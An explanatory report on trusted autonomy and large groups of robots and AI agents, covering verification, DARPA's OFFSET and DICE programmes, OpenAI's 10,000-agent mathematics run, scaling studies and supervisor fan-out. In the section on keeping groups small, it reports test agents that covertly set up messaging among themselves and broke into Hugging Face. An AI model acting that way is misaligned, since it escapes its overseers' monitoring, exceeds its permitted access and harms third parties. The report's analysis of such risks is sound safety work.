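# Trusted autonomy with thousands of adaptive agents working alongside people

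## What does trusted autonomy mean?

Trusted autonomy is the study of how to build robots and software that act on their own and that people have good reason to rely on. It draws on control engineering, computer science and psychology. The field covers single machines, such as a drone or a self-driving car, but its hardest case is a group of hundreds or thousands of machines or programs that change as they work, affect each other's work and share a workplace or a street with people. Groups of that size now exist, but the methods for showing that they deserve trust come mostly from an older kind of engineering, in which a team built one system, tested it and did not change it afterwards.

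### Agents and autonomy

An agent is a program or robot that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out in pursuit of a goal. Researchers have never agreed on the exact wording. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The definition in Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook requires only that an agent sense its environment and act on it, so a thermostat qualifies. Franklin and Graesser (1997) also required an agent to act over time and follow its own agenda. Shavit and colleagues (2023) added that nobody has specified the agent's behaviour in advance, and this condition causes the most trouble for anyone who has to approve such a system.

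Agents can now be built on large language models (programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code), but *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) still found no accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI defines agents by what they accomplish, as systems that independently complete tasks for a user. Anthropic defines them by what controls them, as systems in which the language model directs its own steps and use of tools. The disagreement matters in practice because a program that calls a single tool and a program that changes its behaviour over months can both be called agents, yet they need quite different tests.

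*Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024) describes an autonomous system as one that people tell what to achieve and that decides how to achieve it. The paper contrasts this with a robot in an assembly plant, which may work without help, even cleverly. The plant's engineers control the robot's surroundings so strictly that they can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. The paper calls this automation. On this account, the difference between autonomy and automation depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine, and an autonomous system need not be especially intelligent.

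Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines it as how far designers intend an agent to operate without a user's involvement, which makes it a design decision. There is no standard scale for measuring autonomy, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose adapting the six levels that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles.

### A thousand delivery robots

Imagine a company that runs 1,000 delivery robots from one depot. Staff there load parcels, change batteries and repair wheels. A few supervisors in a control room respond when a robot calls for help. On the streets, the robots meet pedestrians, cyclists and children, none of whom agreed to work with them. All the robots run the same software, queue for the same chargers and send each other reports of blocked pavements.

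The depot's conveyor belt is automated, whereas the robots are autonomous because each one chooses its route and when to cross the road after the dispatch software gives it a parcel and an address. The robots form a group, meaning many agents that affect each other's work. Roboticists use "swarm" only for robots that follow local rules, each responding to what is near it.

### Four ways an agent can change

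An adaptive agent changes its behaviour after release. It can do this in at least four ways, which differ in how hard it is to tell afterwards what the system has become.

Replanning is the mildest form of adaptation. If a lorry blocks the street, for example, the robot works out another route without any change to its program. Nobody can list all the plans in advance, but engineers can at least study the planner that produces them.

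Memory goes further because it lets an agent's past experience change its later behaviour. For example, a robot might record that a certain gate is locked on Sundays and avoid it the next week. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a stored record as part of an agent's evolution only if later behaviour draws on it. In agents built on language models, the parts that can change in this way include written instructions, tools and the code around the model, which engineers call the harness. People can read all of these and compare one version with the next, as Wei, Guan and colleagues point out in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026).

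A change that is easy to read can still have a large effect. Wei and colleagues report that, on spreadsheet tasks, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, went from about 30% correct to about 78% after revisions to its harness and written skills, with no change to the model itself.

Learning while in use changes the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Suppose each robot adjusts its braking after every near miss. These changes leave no text for an engineer to read, and an improvement in one place may make braking worse in another. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes methods that estimate which parameters matter for earlier tasks and protect them from change. Wei and colleagues measure forgetting as the average loss on an old task now, minus the loss when the system had just learned it. They derive the measure for harness revisions, but small permitted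 losses can add up over any series of updates. If the company accepts any update that raises the failure rate at night-time crossings by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, fifty updates could raise it by five points.

It also matters when an agent changes. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) distinguishes change during a task from change between tasks. If a robot changes between tasks, the company has a chance to check it before sending it out again.

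The last case is replacing the underlying model. OpenAI did this in early September 2026, when a further trained version of the model became available while a large group of its agents was working on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. For the delivery company, the equivalent is an overnight update to all 1,000 robots. All of their behaviour may change at once, and Wei and colleagues note that tracing a difference in behaviour to a difference between two models can take new controlled experiments. Replacement is easier to manage than learning on the street in that it happens at a known moment and the company can test the new model beforehand. It is still one of the hardest cases, because so little of the evidence about the old model applies to the new one.

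### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to rely on a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, the extent to which it does what people rely on it to do. People conflate the two in everyday speech. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) traces the distinction to philosophy and psychology, and adds that both depend on the task. For example, a loader at the depot may be right to trust a robot to stop for someone in the aisle but to distrust it on a wet ramp.

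Trust is calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. According to *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026), the public's confidence in a technology has rarely been well aligned with its actual safety. A loader who trusts too much steps behind a reversing robot without looking, while a supervisor who trusts too little keeps taking over journeys that the robots would have finished safely and has no time left for the one that needed help. Better brakes alone won't correct the supervisor's distrust, and a friendlier design may make the loader's mistake worse.

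Some of what people mean by trusting one another does not apply to machines. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* treats reliability as a fair counterpart to human ability, but benevolence and integrity do not describe software well. Adaptive robots are also harder to trust appropriately, because staff base their trust on past experience with the robots, which may have changed since.

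### Verification, validation and evaluation

To judge whether a system is trustworthy, engineers need a specification, an exact statement of what the system must and must not do. For example, a specification might require a robot to move no faster than one metre per second when it is within two metres of a person. Verification establishes that the system meets its specification, and validation establishes that the specification is what people need. In NASA's guidance for systems engineers, verification proves that "the product was done right" and validation that "the right product was done".

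A system can meet its specification and still not work in practice. Suppose every delivery robot obeys a rule to slow to a crawl when someone is within two metres. At the change of shift, the depot is so crowded that somebody is always that close, so the robots crawl, the aisles fill up and staff climb over the robots to get out. Whoever wrote the rule did not account for this crowding.

Evaluation has a looser meaning. The US standards agency NIST treats verification and validation as two kinds of evaluation in its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025). To keep the terms distinct, it is more useful to define evaluation narrowly, as measuring how a system behaves on chosen tasks, without a guarantee about other tasks. For example, an evaluation might find that the robots stop correctly at 9,990 of 10,000 simulated crossings. That result applies to crossings like those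 in the simulator. The definitions are still unsettled, and NIST asked for public comments on how to define all of these terms with its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026).

Verification can take the form of a mathematical proof about the system, a proof about a simplified model of it, or a large number of tests in simulation. For any of these, engineers first have to turn a broad aim into something they can check. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a limit of one accident per million hours of driving. The company could not verify this just by running its robots and counting accidents. At ten hours a day each, the robots would complete a million hours in 100 days, but they would be operating unverified among the public, and 100 days would be far too short to establish so low a rate. Engineers therefore derive requirements for the sensors, brakes and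 control software that together should keep accidents under the limit. Leahy and colleagues expect this step to need new methods when the software interprets what it senses and makes its own plans. The evidence then goes into an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Ordinary practice also assumes that identical units stay identical. NASA's guidance is to verify and validate the first unit in full and give later units only an acceptance test, which is sensible for identical valves. But after a month on the streets, robot 1 and robot 700 have different memories and perhaps different braking habits, so the full examination of robot 1 no longer covers robot 700, or even robot 1 as it is now. NIST notes more generally that evaluation results hold for a limited time, especially when the system keeps learning.

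### Where the idea came from

The best-known early statement of the problem is the U.S. Air Force's *Report on Technology Horizons* (2010), a plan for two decades of research. In it, the service's chief scientist, Werner Dahm, named far greater use of autonomous systems as the Air Force's largest opportunity, but he said the gains depended on "certifiable trust in autonomy". Highly adaptive systems have a near-infinite number of possible states, so testers could never try more than a negligible fraction of them. Dahm thought the problem might take a decade or more to solve. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he put it first when asked where he would spend extra research money.

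The public summary of the U.S. Air Force's *Technology Horizons* states that engineers could already build highly autonomous systems, but only the least autonomous could be certified because methods to verify and validate the others were lacking. An adversary that skipped certification could field such systems sooner.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Test & Evaluation, Validation & Verification* page repeats the finding almost word for word but draws a different lesson. It questions whether proof across a near-infinite state space is necessary, or even in the department's interest. It suggests that hidden assumptions may cause more trouble than gaps in the stated coverage, and it favours continuous testing over occasional stops for approval.

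A research programme adopted the name. In *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy*, Abbass, Leu and Merrick (2016) conjectured that lack of trust was the main obstacle to autonomy. They also treated trust as mutual between people and machines. A machine that takes orders has to establish who is giving them, what that person intends and how far to rely on that person at that moment. When someone at the depot waves a robot into a closed aisle, the robot needs some way to tell a mechanic from a visitor.

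Later events have complicated both diagnoses. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list large companies, including Microsoft and Salesforce, that have released agents built on language models, even though formal verification of large models is, in NIST's words, "not generally achievable". A lack of verification keeps a system out of use only where someone, such as an air force, insists on certification first, and many buyers of office software don't.

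Another line of work began with the relationship between people and machines. In 2014 the computer scientist Nick Jennings and colleagues described human-agent collectives, in which people and agents take turns to lead. Their main example was the aftermath of a disaster. Software proposes a plan for rescue teams and drones, and the responders accept it or change it. The drones then survey an area on their own, but call for a person when they get into difficulty. Teams form for one job and dissolve after it. The participants may answer to different organisations and want different things, so nobody can command the whole group. Jennings (2026) later wrote in *The Age of AI Societies* that the challenge in such projects had always been to make the interactions work, rather than to build a single clever agent, and that the most successful systems kept people in the process. This is quite different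 from the Air Force's picture, in which people certify a machine and then send it out.

### Number, adaptation, interaction and people

Four features make the delivery company's problem harder than the approval of one fixed machine.

A large group of robots has too many possible states to check them all. If each of 1,000 robots can be in just ten conditions, the group can be in 10 to the power of 1,000 different states. Since all the robots run the same software, they also share its flaws, and one unusual event, such as a sudden hailstorm, can stop all of them at once. Engineers call this a correlated failure.

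Adaptive agents can change after they are tested, so an approval describes the system only as it was during the tests. Leahy and colleagues raise the possibility of systems that update their own verification, but note that someone would then have to verify the component that does this.

When agents interact, they produce emergent behaviour that nobody wrote into any single agent. *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it’s artificial societies* describes a supply chain in which every agent may do exactly what its designers intended while the chain as a whole does not behave sensibly. For example, if 200 robots on the streets receive the same report of a blocked road, each correctly picks the best detour, and all 200 arrive in the same alley.

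People are the reason for the system, but they also help keep it safe and sometimes behave in unexpected ways. One person can supervise only so many robots before the work gets worse, and that limit is called the fan-out. Pedestrians also adapt, and once they learn that the robots always stop, some will step out without looking. Braking distances that were adequate in the trials may then be too short.

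## Why do people want thousands of agents, and do more agents do better work?

### What supporters hope for

The simplest reason to use many agents is speed. Suppose a flood covers 100 square kilometres and one drone can search half a square kilometre in an hour. A single drone would need 200 hours, but 50 drones would finish in four. The 50 drones can also watch 50 places at once, which no improvement to a single drone would allow, and they can keep searching if some of them fail. If five crashed at the start, the search would take about half an hour longer.

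Some tasks also need different kinds of agents. A rescue may need aircraft to find people, boats to reach them and software to find hospital beds, and a single machine built to do all three jobs would do them poorly. Using many agents may also help with software tasks, because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, splitting a task among many agents may be a way round that limit, since each agent has to hold only its own part.

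Supporters have a wide range of uses in mind. *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for proposals from DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, is mainly about war, but it also lists natural disasters, scientific discovery and the engineering of complex systems. DARPA expects future conflicts to move too fast for central planning, and it wants groups of agents that keep working after an enemy destroys or takes over some of them. Warehouses want to be able to expand more easily. One that gets twice the orders can buy more robots instead of rebuilding its conveyor belts.

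The benefit of using more agents depends on how well the work divides. Unlike most jobs, a flood search divides almost perfectly, because what one drone finds in its patch rarely changes what the next drone should do.

### Robots in the field and in the warehouse

DARPA ran the OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to let small infantry units use large teams of drones and ground robots in cities, and it included six field exercises of increasing difficulty. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in Tennessee, used more than 300 machines from two contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN. The machines were small commercial products, from backpack-sized rovers to fixed-wing aircraft, and simulated robots took part alongside them.

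The contractors in OFFSET wrote "swarm tactics", algorithms that turn a broad intention, such as surrounding a building, into movements for many machines, so the commander did not have to steer each robot. The commander gave orders through a virtual reality headset, a tablet or a phone, and researchers studied the workload this created. Handling the hardware also takes work. A platoon has no time to change 300 batteries by hand, so one company brought carrier units that launch, recover and charge up to 80 drones automatically.

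Timothy Chung, who managed the programme, said the exercises showed these capabilities were "rapidly nearing availability". The exercises did show that hundreds of robots can take part in one mission in a mock town, but DARPA's announcement gives no failure rates, so it is weak evidence of how dependable the robots were.

The Pentagon set a larger goal in August 2023, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to counter China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. The systems were meant to be cheap enough to lose in battle. When the period ended in August 2025, press reports put deliveries in the hundreds. Replicator was mainly an effort to buy and field machines quickly, so the shortfall is evidence about manufacturing and procurement more than about autonomy. Even a full delivery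 would not have created a group of thousands, because drones stored separately do not affect each other's work.

Amazon has far more robots than either programme. It announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, in a network of more than 300 sites, an average of about 3,000 robots per site. Most of them carry shelves or containers across floors that people stay out of, and central software plans their routes. Because Amazon controls the surroundings so tightly, much of this fleet is closer to automation than to autonomy, as distinguished earlier. Groups of thousands of robots are therefore already routine indoors, on prepared floors and under central direction, while the OFFSET exercises reached hundreds outdoors, among buildings and people.

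### How 10,000 agents worked on one problem

Software agents need no batteries or floor space, and in September 2026 OpenAI ran about 10,000 of them at once, far more than the number of robots in any earlier field exercise. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the group proved that a smooth fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. Mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether this could happen under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents had the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them, and a proof checker later confirmed it.

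OpenAI's staff started with several famous problems. They divided the agents into groups of different sizes, and the agents in each group could message each other, search a stored copy of the internet and run code. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D. Solving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and solving C or D would show that they can break down. Staff suggested A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so agents were looking for a proof and a disproof at the same time.

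Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, settled an easier, related question about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Staff concluded from this that Navier–Stokes was now the best prospect, so they moved agents over from the other major problems and put the Euler solution into those agents' instructions.

They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from every group, and wrote these into new instructions. The group that found the proof had received such instructions. It makes sense to wait before pooling ideas, because if all 10,000 agents can read each other's notes from the start, they can all adopt the same appealing mistake, while separate groups at least make different ones.

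People did much of the organising. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, and the company's own account supports this. The mathematicians chose the problems, reassigned agents and decided when to share ideas between groups. Within each group, the agents did the mathematics and coordinated with each other.

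OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (the word fragments that language models write) in the work on Navier–Stokes. For 10,000 agents, that averages about 270 messages and 13 million tokens each, or 48,000 tokens, the length of a short novel, for every message sent. These averages are rough because the totals seem to include groups other than the successful one, but they suggest that the agents mostly worked alone and occasionally exchanged results.

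In Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable OpenAI model. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

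### DARPA's plan for 100,000 agents

DARPA's DICE programme gives the fullest current description of what people want from large groups of agents. DARPA wants to remove the kind of central direction that OpenAI's staff provided. Most groups of language-model agents today have an orchestrator, a program or another agent that hands out tasks and collects the results. DARPA considers the orchestrator the main weakness of current systems. As a mission grows, the orchestrator eventually has to keep track of more than its model can take in. All news has to reach it before it can send out a new plan, which takes too long when radio links are poor. If it fails, the whole group stops, and an enemy who takes it over can spread false information to every agent.

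DICE would instead attach a small piece of software, called a local adaptor, to each agent. The adaptor negotiates with other agents about who does what and keeps its own agent to the role it has taken on. The agents can come from different companies and run on different models.

DARPA gives an auction as one way for agents to divide up a mission without a planner. Suppose a rescue coordinator sends the order to evacuate a flooded valley to whichever agents are in range. An agent with nothing to contribute passes the order on. An agent that can do part of the work, such as mapping the roads, bids for that part and announces what remains. This continues until a single agent can take on everything that is left. If the mapping drone later crashes, the agents hold a new auction for its task only, and the others keep to the plan. DARPA notes that a naive version would take several rounds of messages,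 so it also invites other methods.

Keeping an agent in its role is also hard. DARPA reports that individual agents often lose coherence over long exchanges, even when they do well on short tasks. If researchers can access a model's internal workings, they might measure how these change when the model takes on a role, then push them in that direction as it runs. With a closed commercial model, the adaptor could only change what the agent reads and remembers, or give it incentives to behave well.

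The programme has three phases. The targets below come from the call for proposals and a briefing by the programme's manager, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (Jha, 2026). The row for messages per agent shows total messages divided by the number of agents.

| Target | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 9 months | 15 months | 12 months |
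| Main concern | Working without a centre | Withstanding attack | Size |
| Agents | 500 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Messages in a mission | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| Messages per agent | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Growth of messages for planning and recovery, with *n* agents | *n*² | *n* log *n* | *n* |
| Steps for which an agent keeps to its role | 1,000 | 1,000 under attack | 10,000 under attack |

The groups must also recover when between a fifth and a third of their agents fail or turn against the rest.

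The growth targets determine whether 100,000 agents are possible. If every agent contacts every other, messages grow with *n*², so doubling the group quadruples the messages, and 100,000 agents would need about 10 billion messages for one plan. If messages grow with *n* log *n*, as when news travels through a tree of contacts, doubling the group slightly more than doubles the messages. If messages grow in proportion to *n*, each agent needs a fixed number of messages, however large the group becomes.

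The number of messages per agent stays at ten in every phase, compared with roughly 270 in OpenAI's run. DARPA uses the total number of messages to measure how complex a mission a group can handle and calls its metrics notional, so ten is not a strict limit, but it does suggest a very different kind of work. At OpenAI's rate, 100,000 agents would send 27 million messages instead of one million. With only ten messages each, the agents would need missions that divide into nearly separate pieces, or they would have to put much more into each message.

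The first-phase figures are also hard to reconcile. For 500 agents, *n*² is 250,000, fifty times the 5,000 messages planned for the entire mission. The figures don't formally contradict each other, because a limit on growth allows any constant factor, but a team that sent *n*² messages to recover from one breakdown would far exceed the mission's total. The later phases are consistent, since for 5,000 agents *n* log *n* is about 61,000 using base-two logarithms, close to the planned 50,000.

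None of this exists yet. DARPA asked bidders to budget for a start in February 2027. On that schedule, the first comparison with a centrally orchestrated group would be in September 2027, and the final contest between teams, at the largest scale, would be in December 2029. All the tests will be in simulation, and DARPA does not require realistic physics, so even full success would not show how 100,000 agents would cope with mud or flat batteries. DARPA also expects central orchestration to remain the better choice for some work with well-defined steps. Amazon's warehouses are one example.

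### One agent or several, with the same resources

DARPA will compare two ways of organising a group, but a buyer may first ask whether a group does better than a single agent with the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this with small groups in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 combinations of nine models (from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic), six sets of tasks and five arrangements.

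In the simplest arrangement, one agent worked alone. In another, several agents worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. The remaining groups had an orchestrator, debated as equals, or did some of both. The researchers kept the instructions, tools and total amount of text the same throughout. Agents in a group therefore had to share the text allowance that a lone agent had to itself, and every message between them used up text that could have gone into solving the problem.

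The results varied greatly by task. The table below gives a single agent's average success rate on each task and the change when a group did the task instead, from the worst group arrangement to the best.

| Task | One agent | Change with a group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 63% | −11% to +6% |
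| System administration and similar computer work | 34% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | 57% | −70% to −39% |

The changes are relative. Under an orchestrator, for example, success in financial analysis rose from 35% to 63%.

Kim and colleagues read the records to see why. To analyse a merger, one agent can study the regulators, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, all without waiting for each other. In the planning game, a lone agent made a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, putting the stone on the grid and crafting the wall. A group with an orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, while a third did the only necessary work. Each step in the game depends on the one before, so splitting the job saved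 no time and used up text on messages between agents.

Across all tasks and arrangements, groups did 0.3% worse than single agents on average. That average is little help in choosing a system, because it combines an 81% gain with a 70% loss. The researchers' model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back from it, using features such as the number of tools and how well one agent did alone.

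Coordination grew faster than the number of agents. The researchers counted turns, meaning rounds of reasoning and response, and fitted the formula 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724 for *n* agents. Under this formula, going from five agents to ten triples the number of turns to about 157, whereas a lone agent needed about seven. With a fixed budget, each agent soon has too little left for reasoning as the group grows, and the researchers put the practical limit at three or four agents.

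They also found that groups tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. A good agent leaves few mistakes for the others to catch, but coordinating them takes just as much effort. The threshold is only approximate, since a single agent already reached 63% on the office tasks and a group of equals still did slightly better.

The paper reports that agents working separately, with nobody comparing their answers, amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These figures measure the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

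No group in the study had more than nine agents, and each trial used an average of 4,800 tokens. A single agent in OpenAI's run wrote about 2,700 times as much as a whole group in the study. Kim and colleagues found how best to use a small fixed budget, while OpenAI spent millions of dollars to get an answer within days. For a delivery company that pays for each token, the study is more relevant than OpenAI's mathematics run.

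### Why groups of language-model agents break down

Kim and colleagues measured how much groups of agents gain or lose. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines what goes wrong inside such groups, using more than 1,600 traces (records of everything the agents wrote and did) from seven popular frameworks for building them. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, reports that between 41% and 87% of attempts failed, depending on the framework.

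The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups. In the first group, the specification was at fault or an agent did not keep to it. In the second, agents misunderstood or ignored one another. In the third, nobody tested the result properly. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that these groups made up about 42%, 37% and 21% of failures, respectively, in an earlier version of the research that covered just over 200 traces.

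The delivery company might use one agent to plan routes and another to reserve chargers. If the planner asks for 40 chargers, the second agent reserves the only 30 it can find, and neither mentions the shortfall, ten robots will run out of power in the street. This can happen even though each agent did something reasonable.

According to Meiklejohn's summary, the three most common types of failure were repeating a completed step (15.7%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) and not recognising when to stop (12.4%). An agent working alone can also fail in these ways, so the figures do not isolate the harm caused by working in a group. But they do make it less surprising that groups often brought so little improvement.

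Cemri and colleagues, quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), concluded that better models will not be enough, because "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" when the organisation is bad. Later events support only part of this. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, in interviews summarised by Understanding AI, said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools for sending messages. Brown attributed the improvement mainly to the models becoming more general and powerful. Better models, trained to work with other agents, evidently solve much of the problem. Organisation still mattered in the Navier–Stokes run, where people decided which group worked on what.

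The list of failures also comes from agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that act for different owners and keep their information private. Some of the listed failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise there, but new ones do, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done the job. Groups of agents from several companies, as in a disaster response, may therefore need different remedies from groups within one company.

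### A better model or a bigger group?

A month after the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI published 722 papers that made the 10,000 agents look less essential. The papers solve, or make substantial progress on, 372 open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* links the results to the same internal model and states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which the public can buy. Nearly every paper came from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. One of the few exceptions to the single prompt was a major advance towards the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI*.

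These were different problems, and most attempts did not succeed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so the agents made progress on roughly one in eleven. The exercise still depended on having many agents. Because the problems were separate, each agent could work on one without coordinating with the others. Many agents working alone may be the best use of computing for a list of problems, while a group makes more sense when somebody wants one particular answer soon.

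Brown similarly told an interviewer that he would give the use of many agents less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes run, because the model itself was so strong. He had no evidence that the problem needed 10,000 agents and thought 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI had not tried this because such runs cost so much.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how quickly returns diminish as agents are added. He uses a measure from economics, usually written λ, of how well a task can be shared out. In the usual form of the model, *n* workers achieve as much as *n* to the power of λ workers would if nobody got in anyone's way. Understanding AI reports that he puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, much the same as for human teams. At those values, ten times as many agents would do three to five times as much work in the same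 period. If the Navier–Stokes run followed that pattern, 1,000 agents would have needed 12 to 18 days instead of less than four, but would have used only a third to a half as much computing. A company in a race might pay for the extra computing to finish sooner, but a university probably would not.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 fit this pattern. The largest improvement came between one agent and ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had longer. In September 2026, however, researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that groups scored higher on certain benchmarks than single agents with plenty of time and resources, and that on one task only the group finished. They had only a few examples, mostly long tasks on which agents could check their progress along the way. For most work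 measured so far, then, a larger group is faster but uses more computing, and it may sometimes achieve things that one agent cannot.

This evidence comes entirely from software, and only some of it applies to robots. Robots also face coordination overhead, because they compete for corridors, chargers and radio channels as software agents compete for a limited amount of text. But the conclusion that a better model can replace a larger group does not apply to physical coverage, because even a very capable drone cannot search both ends of a valley at once.

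### The case for keeping groups small

Some critics object to using large numbers of agents, whatever the gains. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that "large swarms of agents should be outlawed". He does not oppose agents in general, and has co-written a book about them. But he says agents behave well and accurately only if a person stays involved in their work, which people can do for a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Beyond that, he thinks, no person or team could keep track of what the agents are doing.

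He supports this with a series of incidents from 2026. In the best known, OpenAI was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work individually. They found a way to send each other messages, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Davenport also cites Google DeepMind researchers, who argue in a paper that ease of monitoring matters most in governing a shared resource. They expect agents to monitor each other but admit that nobody yet knows how. Davenport would leave the monitoring to people, which he thinks rules out large groups of agents.

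The incidents show that large groups of agents can do serious harm without their owners noticing in time. They are weaker evidence that size was the cause. The agents came from one company and probably had similar training, and a group of nine with the same habits might also have broken in somewhere. A limit on numbers would also be hard to define. Four thousand agents that each solve a separate mathematics problem are not working together, and the Hugging Face case was so troubling because the agents communicated with each other.

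A limit of ten agents would do less harm than it might seem. Anthropic saw most of its improvement with ten or fewer, and Kim and colleagues found that using more than a few agents often made results worse. The limit would do more harm to people who have a fixed deadline or need to search a flooded valley. The same limit on robots would close every Amazon warehouse that depends on thousands of them, although few people think those warehouses are out of control.

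Davenport's figure of ten is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it rests on the assumption that a supervisor has to follow everything each agent does. A supervisor who must approve every action will struggle with ten agents, but one who steps in only when a robot is stuck may manage many more.

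## How many agents can one person supervise?

The number of agents one person can supervise depends mostly on how long an agent works well by itself and how long the person then takes to help it.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* gives a simple formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. Fan-out is the neglect time divided by the interaction time, plus one. The neglect time is how long an unattended robot works before its performance drops below an acceptable level. The interaction time is how long the supervisor then spends working out what is wrong and giving new instructions.

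Suppose each delivery robot works well for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help. During one robot's ten minutes, the supervisor can help ten others for a minute each, so one person can supervise 11 robots.

Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that drives in a straight line until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time stays the same if the map gets bigger, but falls if the obstacles are closer together. A delivery robot might run for an hour without help in a quiet suburb, but only five minutes in a street market. Neglect time also depends on the supervisor, because someone who distrusts the robot will step in before it needs help.

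A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. A robot that drives at half speed needs help less often because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but it also delivers its parcels later. A more capable robot may work for hours on one instruction, but that instruction may be so detailed that writing it uses up the time saved. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that interactions take more effort as the group grows, since the supervisor has to remember what each robot was doing. A fan-out calculated from a few robots will therefore be too high for a large group.

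### Time that robots spend waiting

The formula assumes that help begins the moment a robot needs it. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) corrected this for drones (UAVs). A drone may have to wait because its supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed the problem, so they add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time before dividing. If each interaction in the earlier example also involves a minute of waiting, the supervisor can manage only six robots (10 ÷ 2 + 1).

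The table below applies the corrected formula to several cases.

| Good unattended work | Help per interaction | Waiting per interaction | Robots per supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | None | 11 |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 1 minute | 6 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | None | 21 |
| 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 7 |
| 8 hours 20 minutes | 30 seconds | None | About 1,000 |
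| 8 hours 20 minutes | 30 seconds | 1 minute | 334 |

Halving the interaction time nearly doubles the fan-out when no robot has to wait for help, but raises it only from six to seven when each robot waits a minute. For one person to supervise all 1,000 of the delivery company's robots with 30-second interactions, each robot would have to work well for more than eight hours between interactions, or about 25 hours if it also had to wait a minute for help each time.

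Cummings and Mitchell measured waiting times in an experiment with 12 people, most of whom had some military or flying experience. Each participant supervised four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Each participant used one of four versions of the control software. The simplest version listed times in a table, while the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

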